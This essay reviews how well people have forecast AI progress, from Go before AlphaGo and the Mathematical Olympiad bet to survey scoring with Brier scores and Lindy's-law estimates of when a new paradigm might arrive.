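Popper found the second step convincing in itself, writing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A column in Mises Wire explains the contradiction he had in mind. Anyone who could predict future knowledge would have that knowledge now, so it would not be future knowledge. For example, someone in 1957 who understood exactly how the internet would work would already have invented it.

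The argument holds for the full content of a discovery, since nobody in 2016 could have described the Transformer completely without inventing it. But a forecaster can still know that a problem exists, what a solution would have to do, and how quickly people have solved similar problems. Szilard knew he needed an element that gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, years before anyone knew that uranium would work. In mathematics, people can state a conjecture exactly and bet on the date of a proof without knowing how the proof will go.

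Anyone can later score a forecast that gives a date and a probability. Such forecasts are better evidence than the famous misjudgements of Rutherford and Fermi, which people remember because they were wrong.

### Go before AlphaGo

Go is a board game with so many possible positions that computers long played it badly. In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the victory came a decade before many experts thought possible.

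Some experts had indeed expected a long wait. At a 2012 meeting in honour of Alan Turing, attended by many of the most eminent computer scientists, a moderator asked for a show of hands on when computers would beat the best Go players. Only one person in the audience chose less than ten years, though the wording seems to have confused people. Forecasts based on the record of Go programs were mostly better:

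| Forecaster | Basis | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita, 2011 | Trend in the strength of Go programs | 2015 |
| Nick Bostrom, 2014 | One rank of improvement a year | About 2024 |
| Rémi Coulom, author of a leading Go program, 2014 | Judgement | About 2024 |
| Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing AI, 2015 | Judgement | 2020 at the latest |

Yamashita and Bostrom both extended a trend, but their dates are nine years apart. One difficulty was knowing how far the programs still had to go. In 2012 the program Zen held the amateur rank of 5 dan, and programs were gaining about one rank a year. Professional ranks are much closer together than amateur ones, and the best player in the world was probably less than five amateur ranks ahead of Zen. At that rate computers would win by about 2017. Anyone who treated each professional rank as equal to an amateur rank would have expected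 a much later date.

The trend also slowed shortly before AlphaGo, so a forecaster who updated Yamashita's calculation in early 2015 would probably have moved the date later. Within months, Zen and a program by one or two researchers at Facebook improved quickly after adding neural networks, but this warning came very late.

AlphaGo needed new ideas as well. A 2012 textbook quoted by den Hengst explained that reinforcement learning worked poorly for Go because the value function, which estimates how good a position is, was very hard to represent and learn. AlphaGo used neural networks to represent and learn this function. The textbook's readers could have known which problem needed solving, but not how or when someone would solve it, which is about as much foresight as Popper's argument allows.

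DeepMind also put far more people and hardware into Go than earlier programmers had. Its team had 15 to 20 people, and the largest version of AlphaGo ran on 280 graphics chips and 1,920 ordinary processors. Extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. A trend based on programs by one or two people couldn't reflect this larger effort, though anyone who knew that Google and Facebook were working on Go could have expected faster progress.

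### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems that require proofs. In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a near-term question they disagreed on, and chose whether an AI would win gold by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives Christiano's probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%.

In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, estimated the chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters put it at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached that standard in July 2025.

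A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
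| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
| A coin toss | 50% | 0.25 |

All of them did worse than a coin toss, but a single result can't show that Christiano's 8% was unreasonable, since events with an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve. Yudkowsky's probability was twice as high, so by the rule Christiano had proposed, Yudkowsky's view gained a factor of two over Christiano's. If no AI had won, Christiano's view would have gained a factor of only 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano later agreed that even a factor of two might be too much, because neither of them had thought about the question carefully.

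Christiano had also written in advance that losing would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he thought the bet provided little evidence about trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate, or about crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 were poor guides to when AI would reach the gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the 2025 result was less surprising to people who had kept following progress. Google DeepMind's systems had reached the silver standard a year earlier, in July 2024, and soon afterwards a play-money prediction market put the chance of gold by 2025 at 69%.

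### Eighteen months of forecasts

The tournament also asked about three other AI tests, and forecasters were too cautious on all of them. Across the four AI questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But both groups were too optimistic about two climate technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide to be removed from the air as actually was.

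Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat a simple program that extended the current trend or one that assumed nothing would change. Combining everyone's forecasts helped, but not enough to outperform trend extrapolation. These results are weaker evidence for extrapolation than they seem, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

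Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
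|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

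Todd underestimated only some of the developments he forecast. His forecast that models would manage six-hour tasks by the end of 2026 seemed on track, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. He and most others also correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far.

Forecasters look better in another survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people on forecasts they made around the start of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of the year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine-learning research and somewhat too optimistic about a programming test. They underestimated the result of a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points, and expected AI revenue to be about half of what it was.

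These forecasters were unusually interested in AI, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. They were also forecasting only a year ahead. Several months later, Todd gave a lower FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 than they had given for the end of 2025, although he was more optimistic than most of his panel.

*2025 in AI predictions* found the opposite bias. Most of the predictions it graded had overestimated AI, including several that expected human-level AI by the end of 2025. But it drew on notable public statements, and people who expect little to happen seldom make striking predictions about next year. Both results can be true, because the typical panel forecaster was too cautious while people who made bold public claims were often too early.

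### The surprise in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

Later forecasts were better but still underestimated the pace of progress. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same in each of the 15 years. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at only 7%. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

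Aidan McLau erred in the other direction, giving a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rightly graded this as false, but McLau seems to have been off by only about nine months, compared with nearly three decades for the median researcher. Grading forecasts as true or false hides that difference, which matters a good deal to anyone preparing for the event.

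### A new idea or an underrated trend

To find out why a forecast failed, one can check whether simply extrapolating the data available at the time would have done better. If so, the forecaster underrated a visible trend. Otherwise, something new happened, either a new idea or a sudden increase in effort.

By this test, much of the AlphaGo surprise was avoidable, because Yamashita's extrapolation missed by only a year. Part of Todd's error was avoidable too. In 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small step, though on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

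Extending the trend is not always simple. Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so it makes sense to extrapolate the log-odds, ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), where s is the share of questions a model gets right. On FrontierMath, the best score was 40.7% at the end of 2025. A year earlier it was 2%, or 24% if one includes OpenAI's o3, announced that December. Starting from 24%, the log-odds rose by 0.78 in a year, and nine more months at that rate would have given a score of 55%. Starting from 2%, they rose by 3.5, which would have given 91%. The actual score was 94%, which looks like another acceleration if o3 is included in the starting point and a continued trend if it is not.

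Revenue was also harder to extrapolate than it seems. Epoch AI notes that AI Digest's survey, which Epoch scored, gave an outdated starting figure. But even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19.2 billion, while actual revenue was $30.4 billion.

The misses on the Olympiad and the Millennium problem look more like the result of a new idea. Forecasters had hardly any trend to follow in 2021, and the reasoning models that appeared in 2024 changed what AI could do in mathematics. But the researchers surveyed in December 2024 had already seen the first reasoning model, so they may have underrated an idea that was public.

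The surprises in these cases all came from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI, which were well known and well funded. This is modest evidence against the idea that independent teams cause most surprises, but forecasting questions usually concern goals that large companies already pursue, and people can't write questions about methods they haven't heard of.

### A forecast that a small group would succeed

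In late July 2025, a LessWrong writer using the name testingthewaters published *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, which gave about a 75% chance that a new kind of language model would appear before 1 February 2026. The model would match GPT-4 with a tenth of the parameters or fewer, and would not be adapted from an existing Transformer. It would probably come from a smaller laboratory such as Sapient and keep learning as people used it.

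The writer based the forecast on the reported puzzle scores of HRM (Sapient's 27-million-parameter model) and several other methods that learn more from each example. They also argued that the human brain proves such efficient learning is possible.

Readers were sceptical. One opened a play-money market, which soon stood at 12% and later at 9%, and another guessed 10%. One reader argued that if HRM could already handle language, its inventors would have said so. Another compared HRM to AlphaZero, which mastered board games with a similar number of parameters without becoming a general-purpose system. Someone rightly asked how often promising new designs had scaled up in the past, but nobody had a figure.

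The forecast's wording also left loopholes. GPT-4 was rumoured to have 1.8 trillion parameters, and ordinary open models with about 70 billion were already roughly as good, so the forecast's outcome depended mainly on whether a new model counted as "inspired by" this research.

The writer became less confident within weeks, after ARC Prize found that HRM's brain-inspired design contributed little and after OpenAI's GPT-5 did well on practical tasks. *2025 in AI predictions* graded the forecast false on 2 January 2026, a month before the deadline. If the event doesn't happen, a 75% forecast has a Brier score of 0.56, and the market's 12% forecast has a score of 0.01.

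Sapient released a language model in 2026, but its score of 60.7% on MMLU was far below GPT-4's 86.4%. The writer correctly predicted that somebody would try the method on language but was much too optimistic about how quickly it would catch up.

The sceptics' good score is also easy to overrate. Someone who answers "no" to every claimed replacement for the Transformer will have an excellent record until one succeeds, but will give no warning of that success. Forecasts about broad categories may be more useful. In October 2024 Jack Gallagher predicted that most people would stop using Adam, the standard optimiser, within a year because there were so many promising alternatives, though he didn't say which would win. *2025 in AI predictions* graded him partly correct because Muon, a newer optimiser, had become popular and Chinese developers had used it to train two strong models.

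### When the next paradigm might arrive

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander responds to people who think the danger from AI must be far off because AI needs a new paradigm to reach human level. To estimate how long the next paradigm will take, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

One can derive the rule by assuming that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between two paradigms. Suppose the last one arrived t years ago. The remaining wait is longer than x years only if less than t ÷ (t + x) of the whole gap has passed, so

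P(wait > x) = t ÷ (t + x)

With t = 9, counting from the Transformer in 2017, the chance of waiting more than nine years is 9 ÷ 18, or 50%. The chance of waiting more than three is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the next paradigm arrives within three years. The distribution has a very long tail:

| Chance that a new paradigm has arrived | Counting from reasoning models (2024) | From the Transformer (2017) | From deep learning (2010) |
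|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 months | 3 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 2 years | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 6 years | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 18 years | 81 years | 144 years |

The columns show the rule's first weakness, that its answer depends on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander lists reasoning models among the landmark discoveries but asks about a discovery as revolutionary as the Transformer. Someone who thinks a smaller change would be enough, or that a larger one is needed, should expect a different wait.

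The rule's assumption that the present is a random moment is also doubtful, because people are most likely to ask about the next paradigm when the current one is doing extremely well or seems to be failing.

Past dates on Alexander's list allow a rough check of the rule. In 1976, nine years after the multilayer perceptron, it would have given even odds of a new paradigm by 1985. The next one on the list came in 2010, and the rule would have given a 21% chance of a wait that long. In 2016, six years after deep learning, it would have given a 14% chance of a new paradigm within a year, and the Transformer arrived in that time. Neither result refutes the rule, which is hard to refute because it is so vague.

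The rule also does not account for the number of researchers. Alexander expects growth in research to speed things up, so he treats the rule's estimate as an upper bound on the wait. If research effort has grown by 20% a year since 2017 (a rate invented for illustration) and continues to do so, the field will repeat the effort of those nine years in just over three. Applying the rule to effort instead of time would then cut the median wait from nine years to about three. But if each new paradigm is harder to find than the last, the wait could be longer than nine years. Alexander thinks the two effects have usually cancelled out.

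Byrnes says the next paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, but adds that nobody knows. Alexander's rule, counted from the Transformer, gives a 38% chance that it arrives in that range, a 36% chance that it arrives sooner, and a 26% chance that it arrives later. The rule therefore spreads the probability much more widely than Byrnes does, and it is useful mainly against confident claims that a new paradigm is decades away.

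### Extrapolating across a change of paradigm

Alexander goes further and suggests that forecasters may be able to ignore the paradigm change altogether. As long as language models improve with scale, companies have little reason to invest in anything else. If progress stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the alternatives they already have. Progress would then resume where it stopped, at about the same rate. He adds that a new method would catch up faster than the Transformer did, because companies already own the computers to scale it up.

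Alexander's claim depends on companies having a stock of workable alternatives, which outsiders cannot check. Computer hardware fits the claim, since its progress stayed smooth through several changes of technology. Protein structure prediction and superconductors do not, because progress in each stalled for more than a decade until someone found a good alternative.

The claim that progress continues "at about the same rate" is also doubtful. Progress sped up after AlexNet, and again with reasoning models, which Alexander counts as a landmark. A forecaster who assumed in 2023 that any new method would only continue the old trend would have been too cautious.

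### Signs that can be watched

Forecasters who can't know what the next idea will be can still look for signs that one is spreading. The earliest sign is probably small experiments that other people can repeat. Repeating a score isn't enough, however. The partial replication cited in HRM's favour did not show which part of the system produced the result. Better evidence would come from tests that remove one part at a time, followed by success on a different kind of task. Even these can miss an innovation that depends on scale, because it may look useless in a small model.

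Another sign of coming progress is researchers changing subjects. Physicists rushed into ceramic superconductors and ImageNet teams switched to neural networks after the first breakthrough in each field, so these moves signaled later progress but not the breakthrough itself. Researchers also follow fashion. Many tried to combine Transformers with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a new design that attracted a lot of attention, but commenters on the July 2025 forecast reported no improvement.

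Christiano's advice is to look for a technology that is worse than the established one but improving faster. If the new one is behind by a factor of G, and the two improve by factors of b and a each year, it catches up after

ln G ÷ ln(b ÷ a) years

If an established method improves threefold a year and a new one, a thousand times worse, improves sixfold, the new method will catch up in ten years. At fourfold a year it would take 24 years, and at ninefold about six. Early growth rates are rarely known that precisely, and they often fall once people have made the easy improvements. If a technology has to reach a threshold before it works at all, as aircraft did before they could cross the Atlantic, there may be no trend to measure until the day it overtakes the established method.

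In spring 2026, Todd suggested watching the price of computing to track the industry as a whole. The price had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in four months. It should rise if better methods make each chip more valuable faster than factories can make chips, but it should also rise if customers want more of the existing models. A small group with ten chips would not affect the price.

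A research group's silence is the hardest sign of a breakthrough to interpret. Flerov could correctly infer an American bomb project from the disappearance of papers on fission because physicists normally published their work. AI companies now withhold much of theirs for commercial reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 1% chance of having made a breakthrough, and that 90% of groups with a breakthrough stop publishing. If only 5% of other groups stop, the group's silence raises that probability to about 15%. If 60% of other groups stop, the probability rises only to 1.5%. Groups also stop publishing because their work has failed or they have run out of money.

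Following hundreds of small groups used to be expensive, since a team of superforecasters could take weeks and cost thousands of dollars for a single problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how much of that accuracy remains on less common questions, such as whether an obscure method will work at a thousand times its present scale. There are few past cases for testing forecasts of this kind.
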